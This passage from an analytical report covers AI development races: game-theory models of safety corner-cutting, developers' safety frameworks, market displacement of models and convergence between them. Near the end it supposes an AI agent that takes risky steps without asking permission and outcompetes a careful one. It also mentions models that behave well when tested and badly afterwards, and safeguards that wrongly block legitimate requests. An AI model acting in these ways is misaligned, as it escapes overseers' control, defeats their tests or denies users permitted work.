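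The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital, far too much to buy. Suppose the company starts with $1 trillion in factories and robots that can build copies of themselves. If the total doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion in nine months, perhaps before another company catches up in AI. Forethought estimates that it would double once a year just after AGI, and at that rate overtaking the rest of the world would take almost nine years. Forethought later added that faster doubling is more plausible if the company has already been through a software intelligence explosion. Even then, governments could see the company building more industry than most countries have, and could seize it.

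## Why rivals take risks to go faster

A developer can save time by skipping work that makes its AI safer, such as testing a model before using it or building protections against misuse. It may do this even if a disaster would hurt it as badly as everyone else, because losing the race could look nearly as bad. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model of this problem that much later work builds on.

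### Capability minus safety

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and µ (mu), with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. A team with a capability of 1.4 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.5, so it loses to a weaker team with a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.2, which scores 0.6.

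The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so the losers' precautions make no difference. If the weaker team in this example wins, its AI has a 20% chance of working and an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a working AI, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

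The range of teams' capabilities, µ, determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Cutting safety can add at most 1 to a team's score, which seldom changes which team wins if capabilities range from 0 to 10 but often does if they range from 0 to 0.5.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. With n teams in the same position, all choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. To find that level, suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

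The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team, while losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The expected gain is therefore εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it ε/n. Teams have no reason to change their safety level when the gain equals the cost:

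se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

The risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least as large as en.

With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a range of 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% risk of disaster. Cutting safety by another 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by 0.005. Since winning is worth 0.4, the team would gain 0.002, which equals its loss from the added risk of disaster (0.01 × 1/5).

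With only two teams, both choose complete safety and the risk is zero. Each team has more to lose by cutting corners, because it already has an even chance of winning. A range of 2 is only just wide enough for this result, and a range of 1.5 would bring the risk to 25%.

### What teams know about each other

A team that knows its own capability, but not its rivals', chooses a safety level equal to its capability divided by en − e + 1, up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. Weaker teams take more risks, but the most capable team still wins. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, each team's safety level is half its capability. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3, which leaves a 33% risk of disaster.

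If every team knows every capability, only the gap between the best two matters. The leader chooses the highest safety level that won't tempt the second team to undercut it, which is the gap divided by the enmity, e. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win with a level just below 0.2. That would give it almost a 20% chance of a working AI, while losing would give it nothing. So the leader cuts its safety level to 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. A leader a full point ahead could be completely safe.

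These are the risks of disaster when capabilities range from 0 to 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Each team knows its own capability | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Teams that know nothing about who is ahead choose one safety level to suit every possible race. A leader that knows a rival is just behind has to cut its precautions almost completely. A leader that knows it is far ahead can take more precautions, but its safety level can't go above 1, so the added safety of wide leads doesn't make up for the danger of narrow ones. More teams also shrink the average gap between the best two, from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. In late 2026 the leading developers' AI systems were nearly tied on public tests, and the race model predicts the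 most corner-cutting in a near tie.

The effect of information is less regular than it appears in the table. Having no information is always safest, but teams that know their own capability can become safer by also learning their rival's. With two teams, and with enmity and the range both at 0.5, the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when each knows both. Extra teams can also make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 1 and the range is 10, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

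Knowing what a rival is doing can have the opposite effect from knowing how strong it is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose when to stop developing a technology that becomes more dangerous as it advances. If each firm can immediately see the other stop, both stop by a certain point, because each knows that its rival will stop if it does. If this information takes long enough to arrive, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, each team chooses its safety level only once, so a rival cannot respond to restraint.

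### A race between two countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), examines when two countries would choose to race at all. Each country either develops AI at a baseline pace or accelerates, which means giving less priority to reducing risk. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the other has a probability x, less than one-half, of being first. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

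If the rival accelerates, both countries pay c whatever the first one does. By accelerating too, a country raises its chance of being first from x to one-half, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If the rival holds back, accelerating raises the chance from one-half to 1 − x. The gain is the same, but now the country brings the cost c on itself. Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does when

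(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. Accelerating is then worth 0.3 × 80 = 24 before the shared cost. The outcome depends on whether that cost is above or below 24:

| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 74 for that country, 26 for the other | 54 for that country, 6 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

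At a cost of 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both accelerate and end up with 50 instead of the 60 they would have had if neither did.

At a cost of 30, a country that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, because it gets 60 instead of 54. If it expects its rival to accelerate, it does better by accelerating, because it gets 30 instead of 6. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do.

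With these payoffs, a country should still hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 80% likely to do the same. This threshold is the gain from accelerating divided by the shared loss, here 24/30, so it falls as the danger grows. If the loss were 60, the threshold would be 40%.

A country that is sure its rival will accelerate should accelerate too, however large c is. If c were 70, each country would get −10 if both raced, but a country that held back alone would get −34. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds a similar "suicide region" in a different model. In that region, competition makes firms invest and deploy as quickly as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so.

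### When the race has many rounds

Countries can change course during a race, so Abraham and colleagues also let them choose again in every round until AGI arrives. The probability that AGI doesn't arrive in a given round is p. Before AGI arrives, each country earns an income from its existing AI in every round: C if both hold back, D if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone.

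Suppose each country promises to hold back for as long as the other does, and to accelerate permanently if the other ever breaks the agreement. Let G stand for (0.5 − x)(A − B), the gain from accelerating. With the terms rearranged, their condition for restraint to last is

c + (p/(1 − p))(C − D) > (1 − p)G + p(F − D)

The left side is what a country loses by defecting. Both countries will then race until the end, so the shared cost becomes certain, and the defector's income changes in all later rounds. The right side is what the defector gains in the round when it defects, through a better chance of reaching AGI first and perhaps a higher income.

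If income is the same in every case, the condition becomes c > (1 − p)G. With the earlier gain of 24 and a cost of 10, restraint lasts as long as the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below about 42%. The same two countries would certainly race if they chose only once.

If countries that accelerate earn just 2 more per round in commercial income than countries that hold back, the promise fails in this example, however slowly AGI approaches. Abraham and colleagues find that when AGI is far away, restraint depends mainly on whether it earns more than racing before AGI arrives. Restraint probably earns companies less, since customers and investors reward better models.

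### How take-off speed changes the choice

RAND's game does not include take-off speed, and it ends when AGI arrives. The same payoffs could describe a race to superintelligence, with take-off as the final stage. Some consequences of a faster take-off would then follow, though nobody has tested them.

A faster take-off may increase the first mover's prize, A − B, if a short delay then leads to a large difference in power. In the example with a cost of 30, raising A from 100 to 140 increases the expected gain of accelerating from 24 to 36. The gain now exceeds the cost, so restraint is no longer stable.

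A short take-off may also make small differences in pace decisive. If holding back alone left a country with a 5% chance of winning instead of 20%, the gain would again be 36. But a short take-off could instead make these differences matter less, because they have less time to build up into a lead. Since x can't be negative, the gain can't exceed half the difference between A and B, so racing is never the dominant choice if the shared cost is higher than that.

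Take-off speed most clearly affects whether countries can deter each other from accelerating by threatening punishment. Suppose a country needs one round, perhaps three months, to notice that its rival has accelerated and respond. A race that lasts five years on average has 20 rounds, while one that lasts six months has two. With a cost of 10 and equal incomes, the threat of permanent racing works only if the race is likely to last more than 2.4 rounds. The five-year race easily meets this condition, but the six-month race does not, because a defector has a good chance of winning before its rival can react.

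Speed may also increase the danger to both sides, because it leaves less time to test each system. If they recognised that danger, both would have more reason to hold back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, for example, two firms always race when the danger is low. At intermediate levels they may race or hold back, and when the danger is high enough, racing is no longer stable.

Gan (2026) varies the length of take-off directly in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In this model, three developers choose how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. Each gains from finishing early, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. The central case assumes that they spend half their compute this way, finish take-off in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan calculates that, to explain this behaviour, being a year ahead of a rival must multiply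 a developer's odds of beating it by 2.5.

In this case, a developer acting alone accepts a month of delay only if the safety benefit is 33 times as large as the three would require if they chose one pace together. Most of the difference comes from competition for the prize. The rest comes from each developer ignoring the danger it creates for the other two. If the risk of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, the ratio falls to about seven.

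Gan then keeps the value of a head start the same and changes the length that take-off would have if developers spent half their compute on capability:

| Take-off at the standard pace | Compute that racing developers spend on capability |
|---|---|
| 9 months | 95% (the maximum) |
| 12 months | 95% (the maximum) |
| 18 months | 50% |
| 24 months | 37% |
| 36 months | 33% |

Developers race harder when take-off is shorter because slowing down then improves safety less. Gan keeps the total danger at the standard pace at 75%, so a shorter take-off concentrates that danger in fewer months and makes each month with a dangerous system riskier. Developers who slow down spend longer exposed to this higher monthly risk, which offsets some of the safety they gain. The effect doesn't come from a bigger prize or from having too little time to punish rivals. If a fast take-off were more dangerous overall,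 developers would have more reason to slow down than the table implies.

### When a follower gives up

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s using models of patent races, in which firms compete to make a discovery and only the first gets the patent. Fudenberg and Koh cite work from the 1980s that found that when firms can see one another's progress, a firm that is behind may become discouraged and drop out.

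Suppose firms are racing for a patent worth 100, and staying in the race costs 15. A firm with an even chance of winning has expected winnings of 50, so it carries on. If it falls behind and its chance drops to 10%, its expected winnings are only 10 and it should quit. The leader can then slow down. Competition is therefore fiercest when firms are close. The same is true in Armstrong's model when teams know one another's capabilities.

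A follower has less reason to quit if one discovery could take it past the leader, or if it can learn from what the leader has done. The literature review in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes multi-stage races in which early-stage success usually helps both firms once the winner reveals it. But a firm may reveal its progress to look strong, or to persuade cautious competitors to leave.

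AI developers can copy much of what a leader does, so a modest lead is unlikely to make rivals give up. A very fast take-off might make them give up, because the same lag in time would mean a much larger gap in ability. A company that far behind could stop developing frontier AI and sell something else. A state would find it harder to quit, since the winner's actions would still affect it.

### Where the models may be wrong

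All of these models assume that safety slows a developer down. But some safety work also improves the product, since customers don't want an AI that leaks their data or deletes their files. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should therefore lead developers to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident. The paper doesn't extend this argument to rare catastrophes. Research to prevent those is harder to sell, and the paper argues that frontier companies are neglecting it.

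Followers may also do better by waiting. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a country could benefit from its rival's efforts without contributing to them, for example by using the leader's model to build its own. If being second were worth as much as being first, A − B would be zero and nobody would gain by accelerating.

The payoffs are also guesses, and leaders need only believe the prize is enormous to race for it, even if they are wrong. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, while Gan's central case assumes 75%. Two governments using the same model could reach opposite conclusions from such different figures. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

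People also may not weigh the risks the way the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers played a race of at least five rounds. A safe move took a player forward one step. An unsafe move took the player forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

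Players made unsafe moves about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. Both results went against hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered. In a later analysis of 338 players, they found that people were more likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent had made one. In the most detailed versions of that analysis, an opponent's unsafe move multiplied the odds by 1.8 to 1.9.

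The evidence that falling behind makes players take more risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who had just made a safe move tended to take more risks when they were behind, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed versions. After an unsafe move, the pattern seemed to reverse. The players also risked only their own winnings, so the experiment can't show how people would treat a danger to everyone.

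### How developers have behaved

OpenAI has significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, according to reports cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The models predict this, but competition may not be the only cause. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its main policy on severe risks, explains that new training methods let the company improve its AI models more often, so it needs automated tests that can keep up. Automation could shorten a review without making it worse, but faster progress still leaves less time for human experts to examine each AI model.

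Companies also respond when a rival overtakes them. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini passed ChatGPT on important tests, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman declared a "Code Red" and moved staff and money away from other planned products. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) gives this as an example of competitive pressure and models how such pressure affects release dates.

In Qi's model, a product improves the longer its developer works on it, but the first developer to release wins a larger share of the market. With one set of illustrative values, a developer without rivals would wait about 29 months, when the product has reached 91% of its possible quality. If there are two rivals and the first to release gets 60% of the market, the first release comes after less than nine months, at 51% of possible quality. If the first gets 80%, the release comes after about two and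 a half months. Qi assumes that a less finished AI model does more harm. This is reasonable for errors and missing safeguards, but a more capable AI model can also be more dangerous.

Some safety policies explicitly take rivals' actions into account. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

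These conditions prevent OpenAI from simply copying the least careful company. But the condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet once a rival has released a dangerous system, because a second one may add little to the harm already possible. If every company had the same clause, one careless release could lower standards at all of them.

The framework was still the foundation of OpenAI's approach in May 2026, according to OpenAI (2026). It also requires OpenAI to halt further development if, for several months, AI makes a whole generation of progress possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The halt would last until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. The twofold acceleration that METR found at Anthropic would be well short of this fivefold threshold.

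Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause training or delay releases if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Qi reports that its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on. In Gan's central case, stopping alone helps somewhat. If one of the three developers almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% of their compute to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Those figures are illustrative, but they show that Kaplan's claim doesn't follow just from the existence of a race. The developer that stops would still give up most of its chance of winning.

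Developers have also accepted delays. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes two warnings, a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, and began preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

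In RAND's terms, the incident may have increased the downside OpenAI expected from going faster. Seeing its own model break into outside systems gives a company a more concrete reason to slow down than a forecast does. But this restraint depends on a warning arriving before serious harm, and a fast take-off leaves less time for one.

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is harder to interpret, because it also kept the model from most competitors. Being cautious can sometimes protect a developer's lead, so a restricted release isn't necessarily evidence that the developer put safety ahead of winning.

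Company leaders' statements give some idea of which game they think they are playing. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, a questioner asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Someone in a prisoner's dilemma would keep racing even with that assurance, so if Hassabis meant it, he sees the problem as one of trust. Dario Amodei agreed that a joint slowdown would be better, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

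## How weaker models and developers are displaced

A new AI model can displace an older one without harming the older model's developer, which often made the new model too. A developer can also fall behind the frontier but keep selling AI, or leave the market. In 2026 the leading developers replaced their models within months or even weeks, but the same three companies stayed at the frontier.

### How a model loses its users

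Users switch when a newer model does the same work for less money, or better work for the same money. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter, based on the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

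These prices are for test answers. To get finished work, a business also pays for failed attempts and for people to check the results, as one reader of the post pointed out, and those costs probably fall more slowly. Another reader suspected that prices are low partly because investors cover the developers' losses.

The price of a new ability falls by 66% a quarter at first, then by 32% a quarter after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can briefly charge extra for something nobody else offers. At the initial rate, an ability that costs $1 at launch costs 34 cents after three months and 12 cents after six. A follower that arrives six months late therefore misses the most profitable period, even if its model is just as good. Its costs will be lower by then, but it will probably earn less money to put towards its next model.

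The premium for a stronger model can be large. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it charged twice the price of Opus 4.8, its previous best general model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, Fable 5 scored 5.7% higher than Opus 4.8 on the Artificial Analysis index. Five months later, Anthropic released the stronger Fable 5.2 for 20% less than Fable 5.

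That release began an unusually busy ten days. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight new models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba between 9 and 18 November. One of them, Gemini 4 Neon, was Google's fourth model in about seven weeks. Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reports that Neon replaced Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had introduced on 1 October.

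A developer can also retire a model that people still like. Anthropic has promised to keep Fable 5.2 available until at least November 2027, one year after its release. A business that builds on a closed model must therefore expect to retest and adapt its software when the model is retired. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from users who have already downloaded it.

Some older models stay in use because they are good enough. Around the start of 2026, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed technology chiefs at 100 large companies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*, only 46% of OpenAI's customers were using its latest models, and many companies kept older ones that worked well enough. Falling prices may encourage companies to keep older models. Once a million questions cost $400, another 13-fold price cut saves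 less than $370, which might not cover the cost of testing a replacement.

### First place and market share

The leader of the Artificial Analysis index changed repeatedly in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led in January, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. Anthropic took the lead in February with Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, and led again in June with Fable 5. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in the autumn until Fable 5.2 passed it in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

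Customers have moved almost as quickly. Ramp, a company that handles business payments, tracks which AI developers its mostly American customers pay. The April figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*, and the October figures from Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*:

| Developer | Share of firms paying it, April 2026 | Share of firms paying it, October 2026 |
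|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34.4% | 44.8% |
| OpenAI | 32.3% | 40.6% |

Anthropic's share quadrupled in the year to April, when it overtook OpenAI. But *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't losing customers overall and was regaining ground by August. Only 56.8% of firms paid for any AI in October, so at least half of those firms must have paid both companies. A firm that already uses two developers can move work from one to the other without signing a new contract.

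When customers can easily switch developers, a leader is easier to overtake, but so is the developer that replaces it. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* argues that customers have little reason to be loyal if something cheaper and better is always weeks or months away. OpenAI and Anthropic also depend on few customers, since 1% of the businesses in Ramp's data account for 80% of what the two companies earn from that group.

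Switching becomes harder when a firm builds its own software around one developer's tools. In a survey reported in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026), 52 of the 75 firms that used OpenAI's agent tools made them their main platform, compared with 17 of the 45 that used Anthropic's. By this measure OpenAI was well ahead in the same month that Ramp's data showed it catching up, so which company is "winning" depends heavily on the measure used. Neither source covers the whole market.

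Usage has also spread out. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) found that the "effective number" of developers on OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models in one place, grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. The effective number is 1 divided by the sum of the squared market shares. Four equal developers give an effective number of 4, but if one has 70% and three have 10% each, the number is only 1.9. People who use such a service probably switch more readily than most, so this is weak evidence about large companies.

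### How a developer falls behind

A developer falls behind the frontier when it can't pay for the next model. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Sales have also been growing quickly. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates in *2026* (2026) that businesses spent $177 billion on deploying AI, more than four times as much as a year earlier.

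Suppose that the market and the leader's compute budget both quadruple in a year, while another developer's market share halves because its latest model was disappointing. That developer's income still doubles, but it can now afford only half the leader's budget, which puts it six months behind in compute when budgets grow fourfold a year. If the same happens the next year, it will be a year behind, even though its income has doubled again.

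The same mistake would cost a developer much more in a slower market. AI spending in Ramp's data rose by only 1.65% in October 2026, or about 22% a year if that pace continued. At that rate, a developer whose share halved over a year would lose nearly 40% of its income. One month of data from one payments company can't establish a trend, but it suggests that fast growth has been protecting weaker developers.

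Outside money can keep a weaker developer going for a time. The developer may have to leave the market when customers, investors and any parent company all decline to pay for another attempt at a competitive model. Other companies may then take on its staff and technology. In March 2024, for example, Microsoft hired two founders of the start-up Inflection AI and most of its staff, and the rest of Inflection turned to building custom AI for businesses.

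A rich parent company gives a developer time to recover from falling behind, whereas a start-up has to persuade its investors to wait. Google is the clearest example. At the time of the Andreessen Horowitz survey, its Gemini models were far behind in coding, which had become the most valuable use of AI. In November, Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reported first place on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. The index measures performance, while the survey measured which models firms used, so Google may have caught up technically without yet winning back customers.

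Meta has fallen behind and recovered more than once. Cloutier and colleagues give its 2023 model, Llama 2, a combined score of 39.9 on four tests from the early years of language models, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama 3.1 scored 86 in July 2024, but Llama 4 fell behind again before Muse Spark brought Meta back near the frontier. In November 2026 Meta tried a different part of the market with Muse Ember, a model that does repetitive work planned by a larger model. It costs $0.10 per million input tokens, one-eightieth the price of Fable 5.2.

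Elon Musk's xAI had a good model before it had many business customers. In March 2026 it ranked second on Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, but in October only 6.3% of firms in Ramp's data were paying customers, up 2.2 percentage points from September. The company is now part of SpaceX, as SpaceXAI, and can use what Epoch AI calls the world's largest AI data centre. Kharazian expects SpaceXAI to turn the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic into a three-way race and push prices down further.

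Smaller developers can survive by being unusually good at a particular task. Raman and colleagues found that some developers keep the same strengths for years. Cohere's models, for example, do better at creative writing than their overall level would predict. But a narrow product has to remain better at its task than the leaders' general models, which keep improving at it too.

Cheap models face similar pressure. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, points out that cheap open models are less of a threat to frontier developers because those developers are also cutting the cost of any given level of performance. Kharazian's figures suggest that most spending still goes to the best-known closed models, with four families from Anthropic and OpenAI taking 69.5% in October.

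A model with open weights can stay in use without earning its developer enough to stay in business. By August 2026, Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI's API was handling half as much at the end of March. Fireworks earns money from that use, but the developers that paid to train the models may earn nothing.

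### Whether weaker models catch up in the end

Being outspent might matter less if extra compute brings smaller and smaller gains. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that "meek" models, which developers train on small budgets, will end up nearly as good as the best. They measure performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and use this formula:

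L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is effective compute, and 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can get below. Each year, better chips provide 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make it go 2.8 times as far. A fixed budget therefore buys about 3.9 times as much effective compute every year. A frontier developer gains from both trends and also raises its budget about 3.6-fold a year. If both developers start with $1,000, the formula gives these results:

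| Years later | Frontier budget | Meek model's loss above the floor | Frontier model's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $67,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The gap is widest after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the frontier developer is spending hundreds of thousands of times as much by the tenth year. With an older estimate of how quickly compute improves models, the gap would peak after nine or ten years.

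A faster take-off would make the gap peak sooner. If chips, algorithms and budgets all improved ten times as fast, the gap would peak at the same size after four months. But this assumes that everyone benefits from better algorithms. If a leader kept most of its progress secret, the meek model would improve more slowly and the gap could keep growing for much longer.

Votes on Arena are consistent with convergence. In March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The points work like chess ratings, so a 25-point lead means voters prefer the higher-rated model only about 54% of the time. DeepSeek's best model was 79 points behind the leader, but would still win about 39% of votes against it.

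Raman and colleagues found that the top-ranked model's lead on Arena over the tenth-ranked model was 53% smaller in September 2026 than in July 2024, and the lead over the fiftieth was 66% smaller. Developers also improved most in the categories where they were weakest. When a developer was 10 points further behind in a category such as mathematics, its next release typically gained 4.8 more points in that category.

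Some of this convergence may come from how people measure progress. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that meek models eventually catch up on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers. On a measure without a limit, they catch up only if it grows more slowly than log log C, where C is the amount of compute. That is extremely slow, because even squaring C adds only a constant to log log C.

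The length of task that a model can complete has no upper limit. Suppose a task has many steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that fails on 1% of steps has an even chance of completing about 69 in a row, while one that fails on 0.1% has the same chance of completing about 693. If both cut their error rates by a factor of ten, the difference in accuracy per step shrinks from 0.9 to 0.09 percentage points. But the weaker model can now complete about 693 steps and the stronger one about 6,930, so the gap in task length has grown tenfold.

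Hard agentic work seems to separate models more than conversation does. When the British government's testers compared an open-weight model with closed ones, its lag was longer on a simulated network attack than on short hacking tasks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 may beat Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own set of agentic tests, but they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work. Models also have plenty of room to diverge, since none of the six that Epoch AI tried on its own staff's work in November met the standard it expects of employees.

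The three leading companies are harder to tell apart, even on difficult tasks. On AutomationBench, a test of office automation, Google reports 56.3% for Neon and Anthropic reports 51.4% for Fable 5.2. The main gap on hard tasks therefore seems to be between these companies and the rest.

Whether that gap lasts depends partly on what buyers need. A firm that wants reliable answers to routine questions will eventually find almost any model good enough, but one that hands over month-long projects may keep paying for the best model, and so keep funding its successor. Fogelson and colleagues add that if revenue stops growing fast enough to pay for ever more compute, the difference in compute could shrink too. They also note that when a contract goes to whichever model is best, a developer with even a tiny lead can win everything.

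### What kind of AI competition favours

Competition between models also affects what later models are like. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will evolve much as living things do, even if no AI wants to survive. Natural selection needs variation, a way to pass traits on, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems differ from one another, developers carry what works over into the next model, and the most useful systems gain users and compute.

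Hendrycks worries that the traits that spread best will be "selfish", meaning they increase AI's influence at people's expense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of an AI that helps people build systems that are more intelligent but harder to understand. A developer might choose such an AI because those systems sell, and everyone would lose some control.

A small advantage can be enough for one AI agent to displace another. Suppose two agents start with equal numbers of users. The first asks permission before taking risky steps. The second takes them without asking, and the ratio of its users to the first agent's grows by 10% every month. After two years, the second agent has 91% of the users. Frequent releases might speed this up, because developers choose which traits to keep each time they train a new model, but they also give developers more chances to remove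 a bad trait.

One reply to Hendrycks's argument is that people decide what competition rewards. In Raman and colleagues' model, whoever runs a ranking chooses how much each ability counts, and developers have more reason to invest in abilities that count for more. Raman and colleagues don't discuss Hendrycks's argument, but developers could likewise have more reason to invest in safety if it counted for more. Customers already care about some aspects of safety, and developers have noticed. For example, Google advertised Neon's low rate of made-up answers and reported that it passed 99.2% of an internal honesty test.

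This reply depends on how good the tests are, because a model that behaves well when tested and badly afterwards will spread as easily as a safe one. Harm can also grow while test scores improve. Fogelson and colleagues suggest multiplying how often a model misbehaves by how much damage each instance does. If the frequency of misbehaviour halved every year while the damage per instance tripled, the expected harm would grow by 50% a year.

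Customers also have little reason to pay for other people's safety. Anthropic charged for requests to Fable 5 even when its safeguards passed them to a weaker model. The company later said that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1. This reduction need not make the model less safe, but it shows that paying users complain about wrongly blocked requests. Blocking a customer's legitimate work costs that customer money, while a missed attack may harm only strangers. Regulators, or developers willing to lose some sales, would have to give weight to missed attacks.

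## What earlier technology races show

Most models of AI competition depend on numbers that nobody has measured. Earlier technology races provide a different kind of evidence, because historians know how they ended. None involved a technology that could do research, so each is most useful for one narrow question about speed and competition.

### Britain in the Industrial Revolution

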